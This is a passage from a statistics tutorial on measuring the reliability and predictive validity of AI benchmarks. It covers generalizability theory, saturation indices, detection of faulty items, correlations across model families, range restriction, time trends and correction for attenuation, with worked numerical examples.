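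The 0.64 is uncertain if it comes from a small group of models. With fifteen models and roughly normal scores, a 95% interval for the reliability would run from about 0.34 to 0.86, even if we knew the sampling error exactly. The same problem appears in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks that a language model grades. It had tens of thousands of degrees of freedom for estimating the error, but for the differences between models it had only one fewer than the number of models.

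This calculation treats each model as if it had its own random set of 500 items. Usually they all take the same test. An easy set of items then raises every score and leaves the gaps between models alone, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The errors that still matter are the luck of individual answers and the chance that the items happen to suit one model better than another. For models A and B,

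Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive when both models tend to find the same items hard. Across many benchmarks, Wang found that the variance of the difference was close to the variance of a single model's score, about half of what it would be with separate items. In the 500-item example, this cuts the error variance that matters for ranking from 3.2 to 1.6 per model, and raises the reliability among frontier models from 0.64 to 0.82.

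Repeated attempts at each item can raise reliability further. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error from choosing items was typically less than half of the standard error from sampling answers. If it were exactly half in our example, averaging five attempts at each item would raise reliability to about 0.93. Testing each model once on five times as many items would raise it to about 0.96 with the same number of attempts, because new items reduce both kinds of error. Repeated attempts are therefore mainly useful when good new items are hard to get.

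HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Wang estimates that two models scoring around 50% on separate sets of that size must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Testing both models on the same problems lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Item difficulty does matter when a score is interpreted on its own. In the planners' case, letting the model try every project first saves time only if its success rate is above one third, and an easy sample of projects could make a weak model appear to exceed that rate. Comparing this year's score with last year's on a different set of items has the same problem. Generalizability theory therefore has one coefficient for rankings and another, the index of dependability, for absolute scores. *Evaluating Nonuniform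 Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, reports both.

### Splitting the error by source

Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a book in 1972, replaces the single error term of classical test theory with several. In a typical pilot study, every model answers every item and several graders score every answer. The analyst estimates how much variance comes from each source, then predicts the reliability of designs that nobody has tried yet. For rankings, the coefficient is

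G = V(model) / (V(model) + error)

where

error = V(model × item) / items + V(model × grader) / graders + V(rest) / (items × graders)

V(model × item) is large when different models are good at different items. V(model × grader) is large when graders favour different models. V(rest) covers everything else, including luck. For absolute scores, item difficulty and grader strictness also count as error.

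Suppose a pilot study on a 0–100 scale gives variances of 6 for models, 600 for model × item, 2 for model × grader and 900 for everything else. With 500 items and one grader, the error variance is 1.2 + 2 + 1.8 = 5, so G is 6/(6 + 5), or 0.55. Doubling the items raises G to 0.63, while keeping 500 items and using three graders raises it to 0.71. With one grader, G can't exceed 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, however many items we add, because the model × grader variance remains. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out this limit and calls it futile to add items to reduce that part of the error.

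The choice of grader can greatly affect scores when answers are open-ended. Messing analysed three language models' grades of 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, which also funded the work. Differences between graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Most responses were plainly safe, so the graders disagreed mainly about a small number of borderline ones. Using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of the usual one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much would reduce it only a little more.

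But these percentages do not show how well AILuminate ranks models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* criticises Messing's analysis and similar ones for treating the items, rather than the models, as the thing being measured. A grader who is equally strict with every model adds to Messing's 43.8% but leaves the ranking unchanged. To measure a ranking's reliability, we need to know whether the graders disagree about which models are better.

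*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) did treat the models as the thing being measured. The main analysis covered five models on four safety benchmarks, each run with four scaffolds (different software around the same model). About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on one benchmark and relatively badly on another. Three alternative versions of the analysis gave G values of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and all three intervals included zero and extended to at least 0.75. With so few models, the data can't show whether an overall safety ranking is useless or fairly good.

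A much larger study used more than 4,000 open models from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, split the variance in scores on its six benchmarks as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor (who submitted the model) | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type (such as chat-tuned or merged) | 1.9% |
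| Combinations of these | 27.3% |
| Remainder | 15.0% |

Not all of this is measurement error. The benchmark share mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks, which don't affect a ranking if every model takes all six. The contributor share probably includes real differences in training data and methods. Hardy and colleagues call this share noise only when the goal is to measure the effect of architecture.

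Hardy and colleagues also estimated a general ability score from the individual answers, adjusting for model size, contributor and deployment type. The overall order was similar to the leaderboard's, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the top models stayed within the top tenth. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the leaderboard's top 1% was still in the top 1%. They attribute this to noise at the top of the leaderboard. Some of the difference must also come from ranking models by general ability instead of average score, since a model that excels on one benchmark can have a high average without having the highest general ability.

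They also found that larger models scored higher on average, but the gain varied so much between contributors, benchmarks and other groupings that the slope had a reliability of only 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the general ability score. A forecaster who extends a trend between model size and one raw benchmark score should therefore expect the trend to depend heavily on which models were included.

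### Reliability at the frontier

A single coefficient averages over strong and weak models. Conditional reliability is the reliability at a particular level of ability, and it depends on how hard the items are for models at that level. In item response theory, which models the chance that a given test-taker gets a given item right, the simplest measure of an item's information is

P × (1 − P)

where P is that chance. An item gives the most information, 0.25, when P is one half. When P is 0.99 it gives about 0.01. The information in the whole test is the sum over its items, so it falls towards zero as models pass the hardest ones.

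In the 500-item example, the frontier models average 80% and their true scores have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If we assume for simplicity that each model gets separate random items, the sampling error is 1.8 points and the reliability is 0.64. Suppose the next generation averages 98% and its models differ just as much in ability, measured by the log-odds of success on an item. If the items are about equally hard, the standard deviation of the true scores falls to 0.3 points and the sampling error to 0.6, so the reliability drops to about 0.18. A single reliability coefficient calculated across all models, including old ones that score 30%, can still be about 0.99.

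When a benchmark can no longer separate the top models because they are all close to its ceiling, it is saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its estimated standard error, called the result R, and calculated an index:

saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the top five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or more.

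The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items in the usual standard error formula with its square root, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. For a 500-item test on which the top five models range from 76.5% to 83.5%, the index is about 0.71 (high saturation) with the square root, but below 0.001 (very low) with all 500 items. When the team switched to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category out of five, although their order hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The index is a decent way to find the more saturated benchmarks in a list, but it doesn't show that half of all benchmarks have stopped working.

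The index also measures only how close the top scores are. If five models all scored 40%, the benchmark would get a high index, even though it might separate their successors well. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Only four of the benchmarks had private test sets, too few to show whether keeping a test set private helps prevent saturation.

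### Finding faulty items

Wrong answer keys distort scores most when models are close to the maximum, because a large share of the remaining "mistakes" may be correct answers. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that strong models have almost entirely solved. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place among the models compared after an earlier team removed GSM8K's faulty questions.

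Truong and colleagues developed a way to find such questions without reading the whole test. If all the questions measure one ability, models that do well on the rest of the test should also do better on each question. A question that strong models tend to fail and weak models tend to pass is therefore suspicious. The method calculates how each question correlates with the others, or with the total score, and an expert then reviews the questions with the lowest correlations.

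Reviewers checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. The highest rate of clear faults in any benchmark was 84% (42 of the 50). On GSM8K, the reviewer found 16 faulty questions that an earlier team had missed. One asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, and the automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which is also correct.

Faults like that one can be more common than wrong answer keys. Truong and colleagues also checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found problems with about 30. Nearly all were grading faults, which an analyst can fix by correcting the grader and rescoring the saved answers. When a language model screened the questions first, about 98% of those it flagged were faulty, so this screening could save the experts a good deal of work.

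The method needs many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations, far more than the planners' fifteen. The planners could use published item-by-item results for a public benchmark, but would have to check a private one mostly by hand. An expert also needs to review each item before anyone deletes it, because a good question can have a low correlation with the others if it tests a different skill. The method can also miss a wrong answer key if the strongest models have memorised it.

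### Errors that stay the same

No reliability coefficient detects a grader's consistent bias, or a model's tendency to choose option A. For example, a language model might grade each new model's answer by comparing it with a standard answer, and always pick the one shown first. If the new model's answer is always shown first, it wins every comparison, and a second grader with the same bias agrees every time.

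Swapping the order of the answers reveals a grader's position bias, because its choice changes with the order. Randomising the order turns the bias into random error, which averages out over many comparisons. A preference for long answers is harder to detect, because swapping the answers doesn't change their length. To detect it, the analyst needs a sample of answers graded by people who are unlikely to share the preference.

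### A short procedure

1. Choose the frontier models that the forecast is about, and save every answer as well as the total scores.
2. Run each model on the same items at least twice. On a smaller sample, also try other prompt wordings and a second grader.
3. Calculate the reliability for the frontier models separately from older ones, and give an interval for it.
4. Check the items with low or negative correlations, correct any faulty keys or grading rules, and rescore the saved answers.
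5. Swap the order of answers in any comparison, and check the graders against a sample that people have scored.

How reliable a benchmark needs to be depends on how it is used. A reliability of 0.64 caps the validity coefficient at about 0.80, which may be high enough for a rough forecast but far too low for choosing between two models that perform similarly.

If the reliability is too low, the remedy depends on the largest source of error. More attempts at each item reduce the error from sampling answers, and more graders help when graders disagree about which model is better. If the choice of items is the main problem, the Spearman–Brown formula shows how many more are needed. Raising the reliability from 0.64 to 0.90 takes about five times as many items, or 2,500 in our example. If the models already pass most of the test, a smaller number of harder items may be enough, but if nobody can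 write harder items, the planners need a different benchmark. Sometimes the models are about equally good, and the planners should treat them as tied.

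## Computing a validity coefficient across a set of models

Choosing the fifteen models takes the planners more thought than calculating the correlation between benchmark scores and trial results, because a different set of models can change the coefficient greatly and even reverse its sign. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) compared scores on a mathematics test (MATH) and a test of reasoning about long stories (MuSR). The correlation was about 0.50 across 4,576 open models but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal to model size, which raises scores on both tests and hides the negative correlation within the subset.

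Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recommend using at least ten models, sampled at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods. Random sampling stops an analyst from picking the models that make a benchmark look good. But a coefficient computed across the full range may not hold for frontier models. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks agree less about models adjacent in rank, and almost never agree on the top three, so they also recommend reporting agreement within groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models. A forecast should be based on models similar to the one being forecast, which is why the planners used only models released since January 2026.

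Each model should count only once. Leaderboards often list the same model several times under different reasoning settings, and these near-duplicates make the sample look larger than it is.

### Pearson or rank correlation

The validity coefficient defined earlier is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and then applies the same formula. Suppose five models have these results:

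| Model | Benchmark score | Success on long projects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 2% |
| B | 55% | 5% |
| C | 70% | 10% |
| D | 85% | 20% |
| E | 95% | 45% |

The models are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is lower, at 0.89, because the success rate rises slowly at first and then quickly. A straight line fitted to these points would predict a success rate of 37% for a new model with a benchmark score of 98%, although model E has already reached 45% with a lower score.

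Rank correlation suits a buyer who wants to know which model is better, and it works well even when benchmark scores flatten out near their ceiling. A planner who needs an actual success rate should plot the points, find a curve or transformation that fits, and calculate the Pearson correlation on the transformed scores. Coefficients of different types aren't directly comparable. For normally distributed scores, a Pearson correlation of 0.73 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71 but a Kendall's tau of only 0.52.

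### Typical values

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a matrix of Spearman correlations between the benchmarks in its database. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks (15 according to Epoch AI's description of the method) is 0.73. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A correlation of 0.7 between a new benchmark and an old one is therefore ordinary.

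These figures show that models which do well on one test usually do well on others, even in another subject. They are weaker evidence about real work, since every criterion in the matrix is a benchmark. Some of the agreement may come from the way the tests are scored. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. It found that a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or grading by a language model, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

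The correlations also don't show why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But under the second explanation, a developer could stop improving its models at long projects while still improving them at short programming problems, and the old correlation would then mislead forecasters. The post finds slight evidence for the second explanation in Claude models, which were relatively strong on agent tasks and relatively weak on vision and advanced mathematics.

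### Few models

To put an interval on a Pearson correlation, we first convert it to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

With n independent models, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). We add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, then convert both ends back with

r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

For r = 0.73 and ten models, z is 0.93 and its standard error is 0.38, so the interval for z runs from 0.19 to 1.67. Converted back, that is 0.19 to 0.93. Other sample sizes give:

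| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.73 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.43 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.19 to 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.62 to 0.81 |

Epoch AI required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks, so some cells of its matrix could be almost uninformative on their own, even if the median over all pairs is steadier. Rank correlations need a somewhat wider interval. *An introduction to new robust linear and monotonic correlation coefficients* uses a formula that multiplies the standard error of z by √(1 + r²/2), which widens the interval for ten models to 0.09–0.94.

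Small samples also distort published correlations. As *Using Simulations to Explore Sampling Distributions* explains, large correlations turn up by chance in small samples even if the true correlation is zero, and only extreme ones reach statistical significance. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true value is 0.5, every significant positive result from a study of that size overestimates it.

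### Models from the same family

The interval formula treats the models as independent draws from a population. Models in the same family often share training data, architecture or even weights, so a quirk that raises one model's benchmark score without helping it on long projects probably does the same for others in its family. Livestock breeders face a similar problem with related animals, and *Confidence intervals for validation statistics with data truncation in genomic prediction* notes that genetic evaluations do not meet the independence assumption.

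Suppose the correlation across twenty models, four from each of five families, is 0.73. The formula gives an interval of 0.42 to 0.89. If the models in each family were exact copies, there would be only five independent observations, and the interval would be −0.43 to 0.98. The correct interval is usually wider than the first and narrower than the second.

*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured this resemblance among 17 vision-language models (models that answer questions about images). The correlation between two models' right and wrong answers averaged 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. By one measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. That figure is probably too low for a validity coefficient, because even unrelated models tend to get the same easy questions right.

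One remedy is to resample whole families. The analyst draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, keeps every model in each family drawn, and recalculates the correlation. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Desai and colleagues did this for 53 models in 31 families. Gevers and Daelemans instead resampled individual models from only six families, so their intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling families is also unreliable when there are only five or six, since one unusual family can change the whole result. If the planners' fifteen models come from five families, the planners should also recalculate the coefficient with each family removed in turn.

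The analyst has to know which models are related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) examined 21 models with the same Llama architecture and traced them to six separately trained base models. Some had been made by modifying a model that was already a modified version of another. The tests compare the models' weights, which closed developers don't release, so for commercial models the developer's name is often the best guide to which ones are related.

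Holding out whole model families, as Gevers and Daelemans did, tests how well benchmarks predict the scores of models from an unseen family. WinoGrande's rank correlation with their false-belief task was 0.88, yet the best R² for an unseen family on that task was only 0.48, even with several benchmarks and model size as predictors. A random split of a large leaderboard would hide this difficulty. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) tested methods of predicting full benchmark scores from a sample of items, and held out as many as 59 Qwen models at once. With a random split, nearly every Qwen model in the test set would have had siblings in the training set.

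Even leaving out a whole family can be too easy a test if the new model is unlike all the old ones. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts missing scores from a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and its method is unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table. A frontier model trained in a new way might be one. But if the planners' next model will closely resemble their last three, leaving out the whole family is too strict. They could hold out only the newest model and keep the older ones in the data.

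### Range restriction

Suppose that across all models, benchmark scores and success rates on long projects both have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their correlation is 0.90. A straight line through the data then has a slope of 0.9, and the success rates scatter around it with a standard deviation of

20 × √(1 − 0.9²) = 8.7 points

Among frontier models the benchmark scores might have a standard deviation of only 6 points, 30% of the original spread. The line now accounts for a spread of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points in the success rates, while the scatter around it is still 8.7 points. The correlation falls to

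5.4 / √(5.4² + 8.7²) = 0.53

even though the benchmark predicts each model's success rate exactly as well as before.

The general formula, where R is the correlation over the full range and u is the restricted standard deviation divided by the full one, is

r = uR / √(1 + R²(u² − 1))

Psychologists usually need the reverse calculation, because a college knows the later grades only of students it admitted. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give Thorndike's standard correction:

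R = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

Both formulas assume that the relationship is linear, that the scatter around the line is constant, and that the analyst selected models by their benchmark scores. If the analyst selected them by another variable, such as release date or a capability index, the correction requires a longer formula that uses that variable's correlations with both the benchmark and the criterion.

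Pfaffel and colleagues say that corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones, even when the correction's assumptions fail. AI benchmarks may violate those assumptions more than most tests do, because scores flatten and bunch together near 100%. The correction also can't make up for a small sample. If the correlation of 0.53 came from ten frontier models, its 95% confidence interval would be −0.15 to 0.87, and correcting both ends would give −0.45 to 0.99.

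Whether to correct the correlation depends on the decision it will inform. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes Cyril Burt's complaint about the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an entrance exam by how well it ranks the students who were admitted. The college had to choose among all the applicants, so the full-range correlation is the relevant one. But a company choosing among today's frontier models doesn't need to tell them from models released five years ago, so the uncorrected 0.53 is the better figure for its decision.

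*Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that the right reference population is hard to find even for human workers, because the people who apply for a job have already selected themselves. AI models have no applicant pool, and an analyst can raise the full-range correlation just by adding older and weaker models. It therefore makes sense to report any validity coefficient with the standard deviation of the scores and the scatter around the line, which in this example is 8.7 points for both groups.

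### Shared time trends

Newer models tend to do better on almost everything, so two benchmarks can correlate just because scores on both rise with release date. Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that this raises correlations for benchmarks with scores spread over many years. METR's time-horizon test, for example, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank the same way on nearly any test.

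Partial correlation estimates what would remain among models with the same release date t:

r(XY at fixed t) = (r(XY) − r(Xt) r(Yt)) / √((1 − r(Xt)²)(1 − r(Yt)²))

This is equivalent to fitting a straight line against date for each score, subtracting it, and correlating what is left over. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, provides realistic numbers. The average rank correlation among twelve benchmarks was 0.79, and release date accounted for about half of the variance in their main common factor, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.79 and each correlates at 0.71 with date, the partial correlation is

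(0.79 − 0.71²) / (1 − 0.71²) = 0.58

Two tests that each correlate at 0.71 with release date, but are otherwise unrelated, would still correlate with each other at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.50. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a stronger trend, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and a combined measure of capability across 757 models. Two otherwise unrelated tests that tracked release date that closely would correlate at about 0.77, above Epoch AI's median.

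Much of the correlation usually remains after removing the effect of date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed a linear time trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark, but the average correlation after detrending was still 0.71. Krakauer compares this with a raw average of 0.82, which seems to come from a wider set of eight benchmarks. The raw average for the same five was probably nearer 0.87.

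Analysts disagree about whether to remove the time trend. Some would remove it because forecasters already know when models were released, so a benchmark that only shows that later models are better adds nothing. Others would keep it. They argue that later models are better because of more computing power, better data and better training methods, and that a good test should detect this improvement. Zhu also makes this argument, and says that the adjustment removes real progress along with any calendar effect.

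The two coefficients answer different questions, which is easiest to see from the share of the criterion's variance that each predictor accounts for in the example above:

| Predictor | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Release date alone | 50% |
| Benchmark alone | 62% |
| Both | 67% |

The benchmark adds about 17 percentage points to what release date explains, while release date adds only about 5 to what the benchmark explains. So the partial correlation of 0.58 is the right figure for judging whether the benchmark is worth running, or for choosing between models released in the same month. For the forecast itself, the planners should use whichever predictors give the smallest errors on held-out models, and they have no reason to exclude release date. They may prefer to rely mainly on the benchmark if they suspect that progress is about to speed up or slow down, since release date can't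 reflect either change.

Adjusting for more variables can remove nearly all of a correlation. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the average correlation between its tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09 after controlling for general ability, measured by each model's average on the other tasks. If 13 tasks all correlated with each other at 0.66 only because of one shared ability, the same adjustment would still leave about 0.08, so the result suggests that the tasks share little beyond general ability. One task may still predict another, because general ability contributes to the prediction.

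### Why a high correlation can leave large errors

Even if the planners knew the line relating the benchmark to success rates exactly, their forecasts would typically miss by

SD(Y) × √(1 − r²)

The square root shrinks slowly as r rises. Suppose again that success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the planners forecast 45% for their next model, comfortably above their one-third threshold. With normally distributed errors, the risk of a wrong decision is:

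| Correlation | Typical error | Chance that the true rate is below one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 17.3 points | 25% |
| 0.73 | 13.7 points | 20% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 points | 9% |
| 0.95 | 6.2 points | 3% |

Zhu's data also show a high correlation alongside a sizable prediction error. The average score on eleven benchmarks predicted a held-out benchmark of paid professional work or tool use with an R² of 0.77, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations, or more than 9 points on the planners' scale.

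These figures are optimistic for a real forecast. The planners must estimate the line from fifteen models and guess the next model's benchmark score before they can use the line. If that model scores higher than all fifteen, they must also assume that the line continues beyond the data. Random measurement error has the opposite effect, because it can make a benchmark look less predictive than it is.

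Adding a constant to every score also leaves a correlation unchanged. If the share of patches that maintainers would merge were exactly 24 percentage points below the share that pass the tests for every model, the correlation between the two rates would be 1, but anyone who read the test score as a merge rate would overestimate the merge rate by 24 points.

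## Correcting a correlation for measurement error

Random measurement error pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. If the planners find a correlation of 0.60 between benchmark scores and results on long projects, the correlation between the true scores may be a good deal higher. Charles Spearman's *The Proof and Measurement of Association between Two Things* (1904) gives a way to estimate it. The calculation is simple, but it needs good estimates of reliability, which are hard to get from fifteen models.

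### Spearman's formula

Split the benchmark score X and the criterion score Y into true scores and errors:

X = Tx + Ex

Y = Ty + Ey

The covariance of the observed scores then has four parts:

Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Tx, Ty) + Cov(Tx, Ey) + Cov(Ex, Ty) + Cov(Ex, Ey)

If the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other, the last three parts are zero, and the covariance is the same as it would be without error. But error does spread the scores out. Since reliability is Var(T)/Var(X), the standard deviation of X equals the standard deviation of Tx divided by the square root of X's reliability, and likewise for Y. Dividing the unchanged covariance by these larger standard deviations gives

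observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the result in much the same way and warns that more observations do not fix the problem. Testing a thousand models instead of fifteen would only give a more precise estimate of the weakened correlation.

The 500-item benchmark had a reliability of 0.64 among frontier models. Suppose the project trials have a reliability of 0.70 and the true correlation is 0.90. The planners should then expect to observe

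0.90 × √(0.64 × 0.70) = 0.60

Noise in the trials lowers the maximum validity coefficient from 0.80 to √(0.64 × 0.70), or 0.67. An observed coefficient of 0.60 is therefore close to the highest that these two measurements could produce.

Trials of 100 projects would give a reliability of roughly 0.70 if the models' true success rates had a standard deviation of 8 points. The smaller trials of 25 projects that the planners considered for the earlier models would lower the reliability to about 0.39 and the expected correlation to 0.45. Someone comparing the two results might conclude that the benchmark had got worse, when only the size of the trials had changed.

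### One-sided and two-sided correction

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of both reliabilities recovers the true correlation:

0.60 / √(0.64 × 0.70) = 0.90

Dividing by the square root of the criterion's reliability alone gives

0.60 / √0.70 = 0.72

The planners need the second figure. When they make their forecast they will have an ordinary, noisy benchmark score, so they can't claim the accuracy of a perfect one. The noise in the trials is different, because their decision depends on the model's underlying success rate and not on its luck in one trial. If the true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points, the three correlations correspond to these errors:

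| Correlation | What it relates | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | One benchmark score and one trial result | 7.6 points |
| 0.72 | One benchmark score and the true success rate | 5.6 points |
| 0.90 | The true benchmark score and the true success rate | 3.5 points |

The first row still matters when the planners judge their forecast by a single trial, because noise in that trial will add to the apparent error.

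The two-sided figure is mainly useful for deciding whether to improve the benchmark. Doubling its length raises its reliability from 0.64 to 0.78, by the Spearman–Brown formula. The expected raw correlation rises to

0.90 × √(0.78 × 0.70) = 0.67

and the one-sided figure rises from 0.72 to 0.80, which cuts the typical error from 5.6 points to 4.9. Whether that is worth 500 more items depends on what they cost. If the two-sided figure had been 0.50, even a perfectly reliable version of the benchmark would have been a mediocre predictor, and the planners would do better to look for another one.

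Correcting for measurement error can also show that an apparent difference between two sets of results comes only from noise. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) compared correlations between psychological scales in people's answers with the same correlations in data generated by language models. The models seemed to exaggerate the human pattern. After the researchers corrected the human correlations, the slope relating the two sets was about 1.0 for every model, so most of the apparent exaggeration came from noise in the human answers. Two benchmarks' validity coefficients could differ for the same reason. The noisier benchmark may measure the more relevant ability, but it remains the worse predictor until someone makes it more reliable.

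### What error does to a slope

A forecaster who wants a success rate will usually fit a line, and error in the benchmark flattens it:

observed slope = reliability of X × true slope

This effect is called regression dilution. The formula does not include the criterion's reliability because random error in the criterion scatters the points around the regression line without biasing its slope.

Among the frontier models, true benchmark scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and true success rates have a standard deviation of 8 points. The true slope is therefore 0.90 × 8 / 2.4, or 3 points of success rate for each benchmark point. The fitted slope will be about 0.64 × 3, or 1.92. For a new model that scores 5 points above average, the fitted line predicts a success rate 9.6 points above average, while the "corrected" slope of 3 would predict 15 points above average.

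The lower prediction is the right one. Part of a 5-point lead is probably luck, and models with that lead have true scores that average only 0.64 × 5 = 3.2 points above the mean. Multiplying 3.2 by the true slope gives 9.6 again. The ordinary line's slope already reflects the noise, so correcting it would make the forecast worse.

That holds only while the new score is as noisy as the old ones. If the planners fit the line to 500-item scores but test the new model on 1,000 items, less of its 5-point lead is likely to come from luck. The appropriate slope is then 0.78 × 3, or 2.34, and the prediction is 11.7 points above average. The planners may instead estimate the successor's score by extending a trend line through many earlier scores, which averages out much of the error. That estimate is more like a true score, so the uncorrected slope would probably predict too little improvement, assuming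 that the relationship between models also holds along the trend.

An analyst who wants the true slope can use regression calibration, which replaces each noisy score with the expected true score before fitting the line. Here the expected true score is the average plus 0.64 times the model's distance from the average. In the simulations of *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (2021), the method's 95% intervals had the right coverage when reliability was at least 0.33. Simulation-extrapolation, which adds noise to the scores and then extrapolates back to zero noise, needed a reliability of at least 0.625.

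The choice of correction method can change results a great deal with AI data. *The Price of Intelligence* regressed the prices of models on an estimated capability score to find how fast prices fell for a given level of capability. The log price fell by 0.89 a year when the analysis treated the scores as exact and by 0.75 with regression calibration. A third method, which drew random plausible scores for each model, gave 0.51, but it is known to flatten the slope. Regression calibration also lowered the slope on capability from 1.00 to 0.82, whereas in the textbook case the correction raises it. The scores' standard errors range from 0.03 to 3.3 across the models, so a single reliability would describe the data poorly.

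### Corrected values above 1

Spearman's formula can give a corrected correlation above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) gives an example from a study of 488 schoolchildren. Two questionnaires about self-image correlated at 0.57, with reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation was 1.03. The questionnaires may measure the same thing, but Moss points out that sampling error explains the result equally well, and calculates a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.

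Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found much more extreme values. They correlated two measures of how hard a training image is for an image-recognition model, separately within each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled pictures. Each class had about 500 images, and each measure was an average over two training runs. The corrected correlation exceeded 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by the square root of a number near zero gives a very large result.

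They also proved that the usual correction has an infinite mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) whenever both estimated reliabilities are positive but can fall arbitrarily close to zero. The square of the corrected correlation includes a factor of 1 divided by an estimated reliability. A reliability estimate between 0.001 and 0.01 is about ten times less likely than one between 0.01 and 0.1, but it makes this factor about ten times larger, so both ranges add about the same amount to the average. Each smaller range adds that amount again, so the average is infinite. Using separate training runs to estimate the correlation and the reliabilities does not fix this.

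The correction formula works well in large samples even though its average error can be infinite. If the true reliability is fixed above zero, the chance of a reliability estimate near zero shrinks exponentially as the number of units grows. The formula performs poorly when reliabilities are low and samples are small. Capping corrected correlations at 1 and −1 limits the size of each error but doesn't fix this problem, and it leaves many estimates at exactly those values.

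Li and Ni propose a more cautious rule. It first tests whether each reliability is clearly above zero, and leaves the correlation alone if either one fails. If both pass, it divides by upper confidence bounds for the reliabilities instead of the estimates themselves, which makes the correction smaller. Their simulations used a true correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.2:

| Units | Error with no correction | Error with Spearman's formula, cut off at ±1 | Error with the cautious rule | Share left uncorrected by the rule |
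|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |

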